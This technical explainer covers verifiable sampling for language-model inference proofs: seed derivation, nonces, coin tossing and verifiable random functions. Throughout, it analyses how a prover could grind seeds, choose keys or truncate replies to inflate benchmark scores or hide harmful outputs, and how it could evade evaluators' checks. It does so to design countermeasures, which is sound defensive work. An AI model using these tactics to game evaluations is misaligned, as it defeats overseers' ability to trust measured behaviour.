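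For each generated token, this takes 21 committed values and 18 range checks, plus a table lookup for every vocabulary entry. Greedy decoding also needs a check for every entry, to show that no other logit is higher. Solberg measured 92.3 seconds for a proof with sampling at temperature 1.0 and 92.5 seconds for a greedy one, a difference within normal variation. Those proofs covered 4,096 positions but only 16 generated tokens. With 4,000 generated tokens, there would be about 600 million vocabulary lookups, still under 1% of the 108 billion lookups that such a proof needs anyway.

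### FlashProve-Next's bucketed rule

Song's FlashProve-Next is meant for models with secret weights, which makes sampling harder to prove. Anyone who knew the random numbers could turn each reply into constraints on the model's logits, so the provider keeps its PRF key secret. The verifier then can't compute the random numbers, so the proof also has to show that they were computed correctly. Gumbel-max sampling needs a random number for every vocabulary entry, and nucleus sampling normally requires sorting the whole vocabulary. Song estimated that this combination would take about 218 cells (committed numbers) per vocabulary entry for each token checked.

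Song's replacement combines both sampling methods:

1. Give each token an integer weight, round(2^40 · exp(−j/2^12)), where j/2^12 is its distance below the top logit divided by the temperature. The software rounds j down to a whole number.
2. Keep a token only if all tokens with strictly larger weights together hold less than a share p of the total weight.
3. Divide the vocabulary into buckets of 32 consecutive tokens, and add up the remaining weight W_b in each.
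4. Choose a bucket by Gumbel-max, using ln W_b as its logit and one noise value per bucket.
5. Choose a token inside that bucket by the inverse-CDF method, with a 48-bit random number.

Step 2 is nucleus sampling without a sort. It gives the same result as lowering a threshold until the tokens at or above it have at least a share p of the weight. In the three-token example with p = 0.8, step 2 keeps the second token because the one heavier token has 0.5 of the weight, and drops the third because the two heavier tokens together have 0.8. The only difference from the usual method is that step 2 keeps all tokens tied at the threshold.

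The bucket steps leave the token probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. The rule chooses bucket b with probability W_b / Σ W and then token v with probability w_v / W_b. Multiplying these gives w_v / Σ W, the token's share of all the remaining weight. Ruiz and colleagues prove the same result for any division of a vocabulary into groups. If the first two tokens of the example formed one bucket and the third another, and no nucleus cut-off applied, the second token would have probability 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, the same as without buckets.

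Grouping tokens into buckets reduces the number of PRF calls needed to check each token. A vocabulary of 151,936 tokens has 4,748 buckets, and one call supplies noise for 16 of them, so each checked token needs 297 calls for the buckets and one for the final choice. With one token per bucket, it would need 9,496 calls.

A single bucket containing the whole vocabulary would take even less computation, but it works badly with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. With inverse-CDF sampling, a small change in one token's probability moves the boundaries of every token after it, so the two models often pick different tokens from the same random number. Gumbel noise stays attached to the same token or bucket when probabilities change. Song tested artificial logits that differed slightly between the two models and found that they chose the same token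 95% of the time with one-token buckets, 87% with buckets of 32 and 55% with a single bucket.

Song's weights are much finer-grained than Sable's and reach zero only below 2^−41 of the top token's weight. The noise probably sets a higher minimum, because a very light bucket needs extreme noise to win and the noise table has only 2^24 entries. By a rough calculation, a bucket with less than about a billionth of the leading bucket's weight could never win. The 1-in-10,000 reply that Sable misses would still appear.

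Song compared the rule with ordinary softmax sampling in chi-square tests of 40,000 draws, for several bucket sizes, temperatures and top-p values. The p-values ranged from 0.43 to 0.95, so the tests found no discrepancy. They could easily have missed an error in rare tokens, because a token of probability 1 in 10,000 should come up only about four times in 40,000 draws. Song also reports a more informative figure, a total variation distance of at most 3.5 × 10^−5, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two methods give to any set of tokens.

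According to Song, the new rule uses 13 to 24 cells per vocabulary entry, or 2.0 to 3.6 million cells for each checked token, compared with about 33 million for the earlier design. In tests with Qwen3-0.6B on a consumer GPU, the sampling rule reduced generation speed by 3.8 to 7.2%. A larger model with the same vocabulary should slow down by a smaller percentage, because each step takes longer while the sampling work stays about the same.

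The rule doesn't include a top-k cut-off, which would keep only the k most likely tokens, although Qwen3's default settings use one with k = 20. A provider that adopts the rule may therefore have to change how its service samples. Because the service computes its logits in floating point, the proof also accepts tokens that rounding differences could have produced, which gives the prover a little freedom in choosing tokens.

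### From one token to a whole reply

A model generates a reply one token at a time, but once the reply exists, the prover can compute the logits for every generated token in a single pass over the prompt and reply together. This technique, called teacher forcing, works because the logits at any position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The prover therefore doesn't have to prove a separate run for each token. For a prompt of P tokens and a reply of G tokens, the pass covers P + G − 1 positions, because the last token doesn't have to be fed in. A 100-token prompt and a 500-token reply take 599 positions.

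The proof then applies the sampling rule at each of the G positions. If the first token is correct, the logits for the second come from the right text, so the rule determines the second token too, and so on to the end. With Sable's integer arithmetic, the logits from the single pass are identical to those from step-by-step generation. The random numbers also match, because each depends only on the seed and the token's position.

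A correct reply cut short at any point still passes the same checks, so Sable's statement also includes a stopping rule. Without that rule, the prover could choose among 500 provable replies from a single seed. For example, a reply that begins "I wouldn't recommend this, but here is how" reads as a refusal if it ends at the comma. On a mathematics test, the prover could keep a correct first answer and remove a later passage in which the model changes that answer.

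Solberg's rule limits where a reply may end and also forbids a stop token before the last position, so the prover can't continue past a proper ending. The prover must not be able to choose the maximum length for each reply, or it could cut a reply anywhere, such as after 50 tokens, and declare that length the maximum. Sable includes the maximum in the decoding policy, which the verifier checks.

Many services also let users specify strings that end a reply. These are harder to handle because a string can start in the middle of one token and end in another. Song's specification looks for the strings in the bytes of the text and ends the reply at the first match. The current software proves only stop tokens and length limits, and excludes requests with custom stop strings.

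### Pseudorandom numbers in place of random ones

Replies sampled from a 256-bit seed can't follow the model's distribution exactly, because some long replies don't correspond to any seed. The definition of a PRF implies that no practical evaluation could detect the difference.

A keyed function is a pseudorandom function (PRF) if, when its key is picked uniformly at random and kept secret, no efficient algorithm that can query the function is noticeably better than chance at telling it from a truly random one. Suppose a model gave harmful replies to 1% of prompts with truly random numbers, but to 1.5% with numbers from the PRF. One could then test an unknown function by using its outputs as the random numbers, running the model on tens of thousands of prompts and grading the replies. A harmful reply rate near 1.5% would indicate the PRF, and a rate near 1% a random function.

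Running and grading a model takes far less computation than breaking a good PRF should, so this test would count as a break. A secure PRF therefore can't produce such a gap. The same reasoning applies to any benchmark score or statistical test that a computer can calculate in a reasonable time. A test that tried all 2^256 seeds might detect a difference, but it would take too much computation to run.

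Song uses the same substitution to show that FlashProve-Next's proofs reveal nothing about the model. The substitution works only if the PRF key has no other visible effect, but the provider also publishes a commitment to the key. Song therefore replaces the commitments with random strings before replacing the PRF with a random function. Over the system's planned lifetime, the PRF contributes about 2^−95 to the bound on what an attacker could learn.

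All of this assumes that nobody chose the key or seed knowing what outputs it would give. The definition of a PRF doesn't cover a seed that a prover found by trying 1,000 and keeping the best, even though the PRF itself is as secure as before. In the earlier example of 200 questions, 80 of which the model gets right half the time and the rest always or never, keeping the best of 1,000 whole runs raises the expected score from 50% to 57.2%. The weights, questions and grading method must also not depend on the seed, because someone who knew the seed in advance could adjust them to suit it.

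Once the seed, the model and the questions are fixed, the seed no longer has to stay secret, because publishing it can't change the replies. Sable depends on this, since its verifier needs r to check each draw.

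## Seeds from the verifier and from joint coin tossing

A prover could choose its own seed, publish a commitment to it, and later prove that its replies came from that seed. The commitment stops the prover from changing the seed afterwards, but the prover can still draw a thousand seeds first, run the model with each, and commit to the one with the best score. The verifier then receives an ordinary commitment and a valid proof.

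In the 200-question example, this raises the expected score from 50% to about 57%, or to 70% if the prover commits to a separate seed for each question. The committed sampling key in FlashProve-Next has the same limitation. Song allows only one key per model, so the provider can't switch keys between requests. But if sampling depended only on that key, a developer could still try many keys on a public benchmark before releasing the model.

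A prover can safely choose its own seed if it commits to the seed before it can learn the questions, because it then can't score candidate seeds on them. Trying the candidates on other questions doesn't help either, provided that the random numbers for each question depend on its text. But many benchmarks are public, and a verifier with secret questions would have to be sure that none had leaked. It is easier for the verifier to supply something unpredictable itself.

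### A nonce from the verifier

The verifier waits until it has the commitment to the weights and both sides have settled the questions and decoding settings. It then sends a nonce, which determines the seed through a public formula. To search for seeds in advance, the prover would have to guess the nonce, and even a trillion guesses at a 256-bit string have practically no chance of success. Once the nonce arrives, only one seed is valid, so K is 1 and the expected score in the example returns to 50%.

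Solberg uses this formula in Sable:

r = SHA256(label ‖ n ‖ C_W ‖ SHA256(x) ‖ policy)

Here ‖ joins strings end to end, n is the client's 256-bit nonce, C_W is the commitment to the weights, x is the prompt, and policy is the decoding policy. Each input prevents a different problem. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, so changing any input gives an unrelated seed.

Without the nonce, anyone who knew the model, prompt and policy could compute the seed in advance. A developer could then change a single weight by the smallest possible amount, which would hardly affect the model but would change the commitment and therefore the seed. The developer could repeat this until the model did well on a public benchmark, and only then publish the commitment.

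**The weight commitment.** If the seed didn't depend on the weight commitment C_W, a prover that learned the nonce before committing would know every random number in advance and could train the model until those numbers selected good replies. With C_W in the hash, every change to the weights also changes all the random numbers, so the prover can only try variants and keep the best one. That is still seed grinding, and a thousand variants would add about 7 points in the example. Including C_W limits the damage from a nonce that arrives too early, but the verifier still has to send the nonce after the commitment.

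Without the prompt hash in the seed, all replies generated with one nonce would use the same random number at each token position. Suppose that on each of 500 prompts, the same 1% of possible values for the first random number leads to a harmful reply. One nonce in a hundred would then produce 500 harmful replies, and the rest would produce none. The average would still be five per nonce, but a single run would give a very poor estimate of it. A server that adds its own system prompt could also try different wordings against random numbers it already knew. Solberg requires the client to see the full sequence of tokens, including any system prompt, and to reject a proof that covers a hidden prefix.

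The seed is computed from a hash that includes the policy, and the policy includes the maximum length. Changing this limit therefore changes the random numbers and usually the reply. If the seed didn't depend on the limit, a prover that could set the maximum length could read a long reply and then choose where to cut it.

**The label** is a fixed piece of text that marks the hash as a seed. Sable also uses SHA-256 for other purposes, and the label prevents a hash computed for one of them from also being used as a seed. It is a routine precaution rather than a response to a known attack.

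The formula omits some constants that also affect replies, such as scaling exponents and lookup tables. Sable covers them with a separate digest, which a registry publishes together with C_W when the model is released. Solberg warns that the server must never supply this digest to the verifier, because the server could then choose the tables. If it could choose them after seeing the nonce, it could try different tables without changing the seed.

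### Expanding one seed

A seed has to supply a separate random number for every token of every reply. For a single reply, Sable hashes the seed together with the token's position t. For a batch of replies that are all G tokens long, it gives token t of reply b the value

u = PRF(r, b·G + t)

with both b and t counted from zero. If G is 500, the first reply uses inputs 0 to 499 and the second uses 500 to 999, so no two tokens share an input. If the formula used b + t instead, token 5 of reply 3 would get the same random number as token 4 of reply 4.

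Evaluations usually have replies of different lengths and may take several samples per question. A more general rule is

u = PRF(r, question ‖ sample ‖ token)

where each of the three numbers has a fixed width, such as 32 bits. The fixed width matters because otherwise question 1, sample 1, token 23 and question 1, sample 12, token 3 could both turn into the string "1123". Leaving out the sample number would make all samples for a question identical. Some sampling rules need several random numbers per token, and their inputs must differ as well. Song's rule adds a label that separates the noise for choosing a bucket of tokens from the number that chooses a token within it.

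Numbering the inputs also makes each reply independent of the order in which the software generates them. If the software instead took random numbers from one long stream, a longer first reply would shift the numbers used for every later question. A prover could then rearrange the questions to get a new set of replies.

Sable's batches have a similar weakness if the prover chooses how to group the prompts. The seed for a batch is a hash of all its prompts in order, so moving one prompt to another batch changes the random numbers for every reply in both batches. The verifier should therefore settle the grouping and order before it sends the nonce.

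### A verifier that chooses its nonce

A nonce from the verifier stops the prover from choosing the seed but lets the verifier choose it. A verifier such as a rival company or a hostile tester might want the model to look bad. If the weights are public, as they are for Sable, that verifier can run the model privately with many nonces and send the one that gives the worst result. Keeping the worst of 16 whole runs would lower the expected score in the example from 50% to about 46%.

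A separate nonce for each prompt is much more dangerous. In the earlier safety test, with 500 prompts and a 1% chance of a harmful reply to each, the tester would need about 100 tries per prompt to find a nonce that produces one, or 50,000 replies in total. At the earlier estimate for generating 4,000-token replies, this would cost about $340. The tester could then present 500 harmful replies out of 500, all with valid proofs, for a model that would normally produce about five.

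If the weights are secret, the tester can't run this search privately. It could still send the service the same prompt many times and publish only the worst replies, but the provider would have a record of the other requests.

### Blum's coin toss

Two parties who don't trust each other can produce a seed that neither of them chose. The method goes back to Manuel Blum's work in the early 1980s on tossing a coin over the telephone. It has three steps:

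1. The prover picks a random value a and sends a commitment to it.
2. The verifier picks a random value b and sends it openly.
3. The prover opens the commitment, and both sides compute the seed from H(a, b), together with the weight commitment, the prompts and the policy.

The commitment has to hide a, or the verifier could choose b based on it. It also has to bind the prover to a, or the prover could change a after seeing b. If the parties add the values modulo some number q, one honest party is enough to make the result uniformly random, because a uniformly random b makes a + b uniformly random for any fixed a, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Using a hash instead of the sum lets the parties include the other ingredients, but the argument then also assumes that the hash behaves like a random function.

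The prover learns the seed first, because it already knows a when b arrives. It can run the whole evaluation before opening its commitment, and quit if it dislikes the score. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) treats such an early exit as detectable and discards the result, so the other party knows that someone quit but gets no score.

The parties can also swap roles, so that the verifier commits first, opens last, and learns the seed before the prover does. If the weights are secret, the verifier can't tell what the seed will produce and has no reason to quit, so this order suits closed models better. The prover can still refuse to answer once it learns the seed, as it can with a simple nonce.

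### The server nonce in FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next also uses a value from each side, but the server can grind its own nonce because it chooses second. The client sends a nonce of at least 128 bits with its request, and the server then picks its 256-bit nonce without having committed to anything beforehand. The server has to send its nonce at the start of the reply, so grinding would delay the first token. However, an evaluator can't easily tell that delay from one caused by a busy server.

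The client nonce prevents the server from replaying an old reply with its proof. The server nonce protects the model's secrecy. If the noise depended only on the client's choices and a fixed key, a client could reuse a nonce to keep the noise the same, make small changes to the request, and learn about the logits by watching when the chosen token changed. A fresh server nonce gives every request new noise, whatever the client does. Song makes this nonce random because a counter would let each client see how many requests the service had received from others.

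A joint coin toss would still prevent the client from predicting or repeating the noise, and would also prevent the server from choosing it. The server would commit to its nonce before seeing the client's, then reveal it at the start of the reply. To avoid an extra message for each request, the server could publish a numbered list of commitments in advance. Each request would have to use the next commitment on the list, because a server that could pick any of a hundred unused commitments would again have a hundred seeds to choose from. The protocol would also need a rule for what happens after a failed attempt, since Song's server draws a new nonce for every attempt.

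Song already uses this order for another purpose. In one mode of FlashProve-Next, the server sends a hash of its committed computation when the reply ends. The client records this hash and only then releases a random value, which determines the parts of the computation that the proof must check. This mode uses 153 spot checks instead of 315, though its target security level is also lower. It doesn't prevent seed grinding, because the reply exists before the client releases its value, but it shows that the extra exchange is practical and that the client has to keep its own record. Song's verifier rejects a proof unless the client supplies both the hash and the random value it recorded.

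### Noise that nobody chose

Differential privacy has a very similar problem. It protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person's data was included. An organisation that picks the noise itself can push the statistic in the direction it wants and blame the difference on privacy. *VDDP* (2025) points out that ordinary soundness is not enough when a random procedure has many valid outputs, which is also true of language models.

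The noise also has to stay secret, because anyone who knew it could subtract it. An ordinary coin toss would reveal it to both sides. Biswas and Cormode solve this for counts, using the number of heads in a long series of coin tosses as the noise. For each toss:

1. The prover commits to a private bit v and proves that it is 0 or 1.
2. The prover and verifier toss a public coin b.
3. The prover uses v XOR b as the noise bit, which is v if b is 0 and 1 − v if b is 1.

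A fair b makes the noise bit, v XOR b, fair even if the prover always chooses v = 0. The verifier doesn't know v, so it doesn't learn the noise bit. It can still turn the commitment to v into a commitment to v XOR b, add up all the committed bits, and check the published count against the total. Here too, the prover must commit to v before seeing b, because otherwise it could choose v to get any noise bit it liked.

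The same idea works for a language model whose provider wants to keep its random numbers secret. The provider commits to a private value a, receives b from the client, and proves in zero knowledge that it computed the seed from b and the committed a, without ever opening a. A language model also needs far fewer joint tosses. Biswas and Cormode's formula gives about 1,450 tosses for the noise in one count at a privacy level of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, whereas one toss for a 256-bit seed can supply the random numbers for a whole evaluation through a PRF.

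Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, study a version in which people add noise to their own data before sending it to a server. The person's device is the prover, and the server is the verifier. In the simplest protocol, the server sends a random challenge, and the device replies with a noisy report that depends on the challenge and on its own random numbers. FlashProve-Next uses the same order and fails in the same way, because the device can keep drawing new random numbers until it gets a favorable report.

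Sun and colleagues prove that if an honest device would produce a favourable report with a non-negligible probability of at most 0.5, a cheating device can produce one almost every time. Cheating therefore raises the probability by at least about 0.5.

Their remedy adds one message at the beginning, in which the device commits to its data and its random numbers. The server then sends its own random numbers, and the device returns the report with a proof. The commitment has to cover the data because otherwise the device could change its data to suit the server's random numbers. The equivalent for a language model is to fix the weights and prompts before the seed is chosen. Sun and colleagues tested the protocol with two methods of adding noise, measuring the computation time and modelling the network delay. The average time per device stayed below half a second in every setting. Proving a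 language model's reply takes much longer than that, so one more short message would add little to the total time.

A device can still withhold an unfavorable report. An earlier protocol, Verity, prevents this by having the device compute on encrypted data, so it cannot read its own report. According to figures cited by Sun and colleagues, one report with a yes-or-no answer took more than 23 minutes of computation on each side. Generating a language model's whole reply this way would take far more, so evaluators need other ways to handle withheld replies.

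### Who a private nonce convinces

A verifier that picks a random nonce knows that the prover couldn't have predicted it, but nobody else knows this. Suppose a developer publishes a nonce, a set of replies and a valid proof. An outsider can check that the seed follows from the nonce, but not where the nonce came from. The developer may have acted as the client, tried a thousand nonces and published the best run. In the example, that would give the same 57% as choosing the seed directly.

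A signature from an outside evaluator shows who vouches for the nonce, but not that the evaluator chose it at random or sent it only once. Similarly, the record of a joint coin toss doesn't prove to an outsider who trusts neither side that the seed was random, because the two sides could have agreed on a seed first and then written down commitments and values that lead to it. The record is more convincing when the two sides have opposing interests, such as a developer and a regulator looking for faults.

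More participants make collusion harder, and Biswas and Cormode's version of the toss works for any number of parties. Each party commits to a random number, then all of them open their commitments, and the result is the sum of the numbers modulo q. The result is random as long as at least one party is honest and everyone completes the toss.

The participants have to open their commitments in the reverse of the order in which they made them, because Biswas and Cormode use commitments that anyone can add and subtract without opening them. With two participants, the second could use the first one's commitment to m to make a commitment to k − m, without knowing m. If the first participant then opened m, the second could open k − m and force the sum to be k. Opening in reverse order prevents this, because the second participant has to reveal its number before it knows m.

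A developer could invite a regulator, a university and a competitor to take part in a joint coin toss. An outsider would need to trust only one of them, but any participant could stop the toss by failing to respond. People who trust none of the participants would need a source of randomness they can check for themselves, such as a public randomness beacon.

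## Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) lets a prover compute seeds alone and later prove that each was the only seed it could have used. Client nonces and joint coin tosses require another party to send a fresh value for every seed.

*Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) introduced verifiable random functions (VRFs) to fix a weakness of ordinary pseudorandom functions (PRFs). Without the key, nobody can distinguish a PRF output from a random string, so the key holder can report a false output undetected. Publishing the key would expose a false output, but would also let everyone compute all future outputs. With a VRF, the key holder can prove that an individual output is correct while the others stay unpredictable.

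### Four algorithms and two guarantees

A VRF consists of four algorithms:

- **Key generation** produces a secret key SK and a public key PK.
- **Evaluation** uses SK to compute the output β for an input α, and always gives the same β for the same α.
- **Proving** uses SK to produce a proof that β is correct.
- **Verification** checks the proof against PK, α and β.

Uniqueness means that nobody can produce accepted proofs of two different outputs for the same public key and input. Micali and colleagues require this for every public key, including one that a cheater has deliberately generated incorrectly.

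In the test that defines pseudorandomness, an attacker receives an honestly generated public key and may request outputs and proofs for any inputs. It then chooses an input it has not yet queried and receives either the true output or a random string. The VRF is pseudorandom if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing at telling which one it received.

Pseudorandomness therefore keeps outsiders from predicting the prover's seeds. Because the prover knows SK and can compute every output, only uniqueness restricts it.

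Only the key holder can make an ordinary digital signature, and anyone can check it, but many signature schemes allow several valid signatures on the same message. A prover who obtained its seed by hashing a signature could sign the message a thousand times and keep the best result. A rule against using randomness in signing wouldn't help, because the verifier can't check that the signer obeyed it, so the verification algorithm itself has to reject all but one value for each message.

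### The elliptic-curve construction

The internet specification *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (RFC 9381), by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes one VRF based on RSA and another based on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points that one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number x is easy, but working out x from the result is infeasible on a suitable curve. The multiples of a fixed point B form a group whose size is a large prime q. The secret key is a number x, and the public key is the point Y = xB.

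For an input α, the prover does the following:

1. Hash α and the public key to a curve point H.
2. Compute Γ = xH.
3. Choose a one-time number k and compute c = hash(Y, H, Γ, kB, kH).
4. Compute s = k + cx modulo q.
5. Send (Γ, c, s) as the proof and use β = hash(Γ) as the output.

The numbers c and s show that the same x turns B into Y and H into Γ. The verifier computes

U = sB − cY

V = sH − cΓ

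and checks that hash(Y, H, Γ, U, V) equals c. For an honest proof, U = (k + cx)B − cxB = kB, and in the same way V = kH, so the verifier hashes exactly what the prover hashed.

The same arithmetic works with integers modulo 101, although they keep nothing secret because anyone can find x by dividing Y by B. Take B = 1, x = 20 and H = 37. Then Y = 20 and Γ = 20 × 37 = 740, which is 33 modulo 101. With k = 5 and a hash value of c = 7, s = 5 + 7 × 20 = 145, which is 44 modulo 101. The verifier computes U = 44 − 7 × 20 = −96, which is 5 modulo 101 and equals kB. It also computes V = 44 × 37 − 7 × 33 = 1,397, which is 84 modulo 101 and equals kH. If the prover had sent Γ = 34 instead, V would have been 77 and the check would have failed.

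A cheating prover could try putting other points into the hash. Suppose it claims Γ = x′H with a wrong x′, and hashes uB and vH in place of kB and kH. To pass, it needs

s − cx = u and s − cx′ = v

and subtracting gives c(x′ − x) = u − v. Only one value of c satisfies this, and the prover learns c only after fixing everything else. Since c has 128 bits, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 2^−128. This argument doesn't depend on x being secret. A leaked key would let outsiders predict the seeds, but it wouldn't give the prover a second seed for any input.

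The last step hashes only Γ because the prover can make many valid proofs for one input by changing k. These proofs all have the same Γ but different c and s. If a protocol hashed the whole proof to get the seed, the prover could grind the seed by trying different values of k.

The curve edwards25519, one of the two in RFC 9381, needs another precaution. It has eight times as many points as the group generated by B, so a prover could add one of eight special points to Γ and still pass the check after a few tries. The specification therefore multiplies Γ by eight before hashing, which cancels the added point. Without this step, the prover could have up to eight seeds per input. In the earlier example of a 200-question benchmark with a true score of 50%, choosing the best of eight whole runs would raise the score by about 3.2 points.

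NCC Group's *Rigging the Vote* (2023) describes an implementation oversight that destroyed a VRF's uniqueness. Some blockchains use VRFs to select voting committees, so an attacker could exploit such a flaw to rig a vote.

### Computing seeds without a live verifier

To use a VRF for sampling, the prover first registers a public key. Its input α can contain the same things that Solberg's Sable hashes, apart from the nonce:

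α = label ‖ C_W ‖ questions ‖ policy

Here C_W is the commitment to the weights. The prover computes β, uses it as the seed r, runs the model, and publishes β with both the VRF proof and the inference proof. The verifier checks the VRF proof separately, then checks the inference proof for that seed. The VRF proof is only 80 bytes on edwards25519, and the inference proof need not include any elliptic-curve arithmetic.

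Until the prover releases β, nobody else can predict the random numbers. If the seed is the VRF output for an input that includes the nonce, a hostile tester can't compute the seed and so can't search for a nonce that makes a public model look bad. The registered key serves the same purpose as the prover's commitment in a coin toss. One key works for many tosses because each proof reveals only one output.

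A VRF proof doesn't keep the input α secret. Goldberg and colleagues warn that anyone with the public key and a proof can test guesses for α. An evaluator with confidential questions should therefore put a salted commitment to them into α rather than a plain hash, which would let outsiders confirm a guess at a short question.

If the evaluation takes several samples per question, α must also include a sample number, and the protocol must fix the allowed numbers in advance, such as 1 to 4. Otherwise, the prover could try a thousand numbers and report the best output.

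### Trying many keys or inputs

A VRF has one valid output for each combination of key and input, but the prover may be able to choose the combination. If the prover already knows the questions and everything else in α, it can generate a thousand key pairs, run the benchmark with each resulting seed, and register the key that gave the highest score. As with seeds chosen directly, this raises the expected score in the example to about 57%, or to 70% if the protocol accepts a different key for each question. Generating a key takes a tiny fraction of a second, so almost all the computation goes into running the model.

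A prover with a fixed key can do the same by varying the input, because even a tiny change to the weights or the prompts gives a new seed with a valid proof.

Micali and colleagues suggest that a VRF could be useful even if the owner supplies the public key together with the outputs, because the owner would then have few choices compared with the number of possible long outputs. But edwards25519 has about 2^252 possible keys, so this limit does nothing against seed grinding.

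### Malformed keys

So far, the prover has had to know α before it registers a key, but with a malformed key it might predict outputs even for inputs it hasn't seen. Uniqueness doesn't rule this out, because a constant function also has only one output for each input.

In the elliptic-curve VRF, a prover could choose the secret key x = 0. Then Γ = 0 · H is the same point for every H, and the proof still passes. RFC 9381 has an optional check, validate_key, that rejects such keys. On edwards25519, it multiplies the public key Y by eight and rejects Y if the result is the curve's zero point. The verifier needs to run it only once per key. With any key that passes, different points H give different outputs, barring a hash collision.

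With this check, the elliptic-curve VRF has a property that Goldberg and colleagues call unpredictability under malicious key generation. If the input is unpredictable enough to the prover, the output looks uniformly random no matter how the prover generated the key. The RSA version lacks this property, and a malformed RSA key may allow several valid outputs for one input. Evaluators should avoid the RSA version unless the prover also proves that its key is well formed.

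Sampling can be biased even if the prover can't guess a whole output. For example, a malformed key might always produce an output whose first bit is 0, while the other 255 bits remain unpredictable. If the sampling software read the output directly as a number u between 0 and 1, u would always be below 0.5. The inverse-CDF method would then always select a refusal token that covers the first 60% of the interval.

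*Unbiasable Verifiable Random Functions* (Giunta and Stewart, 2024) proposes a stricter property that excludes such keys. In its test, an attacker first publishes a set of keys and names an event. A referee then draws random inputs, and the attacker returns outputs with proofs. The VRF is unbiasable if the event happens at most negligibly more often than it would with truly random outputs. The test also covers relations between keys. In the paper's example, each poker player's card comes from their own VRF key, and two colluding players make keys that deal them the same card.

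This is very close to what an evaluator needs. In the example, the event can be a score of at least 57%, which happens in roughly one run in a thousand. With an unbiasable VRF and a random input drawn after registration, no choice of key makes such a score noticeably more likely.

Unbiasability applies only when withholding outputs can't make the named event more likely. "The average of the published runs is at least 57%" doesn't qualify, because a prover could publish only its good runs. Withholding is also a practical problem for blockchains. The Cardano blockchain project's explainer *grinding attack* describes attackers who hold back blocks or VRF outputs to influence the next seed. The attack becomes meaningfully feasible for someone with roughly 20% of the stake, the currency that gives participants their weight.

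An unbiasable VRF also doesn't help if a developer can register a thousand keys and choose later which one to use. Each key gives a perfectly random seed, but the best of the thousand seeds still gives about 57%.

Fortunately, unbiasability is cheap to achieve if one assumes that a hash behaves like a random function. Giunta and Stewart show that it is enough to hash the output of a suitable function F together with the input and the public key:

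β = hash(F(α), α, PK)

When α is hashed along with F(α), a new α gives a new β even if a malformed key makes F constant. Hashing F(α) alone also works if random inputs and different keys lead to different values of F(α). The elliptic-curve VRF hashes F(α) alone, and it should meet this condition when the key check is on. As a precaution, a protocol could still derive the seed by hashing β, α and PK together, which adds almost no computation.

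VRFs that avoid this assumption about hashes do much worse. Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues examined 20 of them in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions* (2025) and found that none was fully unbiasable. For 13 of them, a cheater could even predict whole outputs far more often than by chance.

One attack by Carnemolla and colleagues works on VRFs whose key contains secret numbers a_0, a_1, …, a_n. For an n-bit input, the function multiplies a_0 by every a_i for which the i-th input bit is 1. The attacker picks a number w and sets a_i = w^i for i from 1 to n, so the output depends only on the sum of the positions of the 1 bits. With 256-bit inputs, that sum lies between 0 and 32,896, so the key has at most 32,897 different outputs for its 2^256 possible inputs. A prover could compute them all in advance and train its model to do well with those seeds. For one such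 VRF, Carnemolla and colleagues argue that no efficient additional check could reliably catch a disguised version of the attack.

### Registering the key before the input is known

All these guarantees against a cheating prover assume that it fixes its key before it knows the input. An evaluation should therefore go in this order:

1. The prover registers one public key in a place where it can't replace it, and the verifier checks the key.
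2. The prover commits to the weights, and both sides settle the questions, sample numbers and decoding policy.
3. A value b appears that nobody could have predicted during the earlier steps.
4. The prover computes r = VRF(SK, label ‖ C_W ‖ questions ‖ policy ‖ b).

Steps 1 and 2 can happen in either order, but b must come after both. Otherwise, the prover could still try many keys or many slightly different models.

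Even a little uncertainty about b makes trying keys much less rewarding. Suppose b is equally likely to be any of m values. The prover can then only look for a key that does well on average over all m. Averaging over m runs divides the standard deviation by √m, so the expected gain from K keys is

(σ / √m) · E[max of K standard normals]

and the search takes K · m runs. In the example with 1,000 keys, the gain is 7.2 points if the prover knows b. With 100 possible values it falls to 0.7 points and takes 100,000 runs. With a 256-bit b, the prover gains practically nothing.

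The value b can be a verifier's nonce or come from a public randomness beacon. New questions can also serve as b if the prover can't influence them and an independent evaluator writes them after the prover has registered its key and committed to its weights. Questions from a public benchmark are unsuitable because the prover already knows them.

If b comes from a beacon that nobody controls, hashing b with the other inputs is simpler than using a VRF and protects against the prover just as well. A VRF is worth the extra work if whoever supplies b might want the model to look bad, or if the random numbers should stay secret after b becomes public.

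### A PRF key committed inside the inference proof

Micali and colleagues also considered committing to an ordinary PRF key and proving each output in zero knowledge. They wanted to avoid this because the proofs needed either live interaction or a shared random string that someone had to choose. With Fiat-Shamir, a hash can now replace the interaction, and Song's FlashProve-Next uses a committed key in this way. Its model identifier includes a commitment to a hidden configuration containing the sampling key. Inside the circuit (the set of equations being proved), every inference proof opens this configuration and computes the sampling noise from the key.

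In the VRF protocol above, the verifier learns the seed and can compute every random number. In Song's design, the verifier sees the two nonces and a number for the key's period of use, but none of the random numbers, so the design suits models with secret weights.

**What the circuit must prove.** A provider could also keep a VRF output secret, but would then have to prove the elliptic-curve calculation inside the circuit. This is awkward because the curve uses numbers of about 255 bits and Song's system works with 64-bit ones. Song instead builds the PRF from Poseidon2, a hash designed for such circuits. For a model the size of Qwen3-0.6B, opening the whole hidden configuration takes 300,000 to 400,000 committed numbers per proof, less than 0.03% of the 1.47 billion in one of Song's complete proofs for that model.

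A VRF proof can be verified on its own, whereas the uniqueness of Song's noise depends on both the commitment and the inference proof. Unique noise doesn't guarantee a unique reply, because Song's default thresholds allow many tokens to be chosen without regard to the noise.

A hidden key also makes duplicates hard to spot. Carnemolla and colleagues show that someone can commit twice to the same PRF key and get two public keys that look unrelated but always give the same outputs. A developer could use this to test two models with identical random numbers while the evaluator believes the tests are independent. Including the public commitment in the PRF's input prevents this. In the elliptic-curve VRF, the same secret always gives the same public key, so anyone can see the duplicate.

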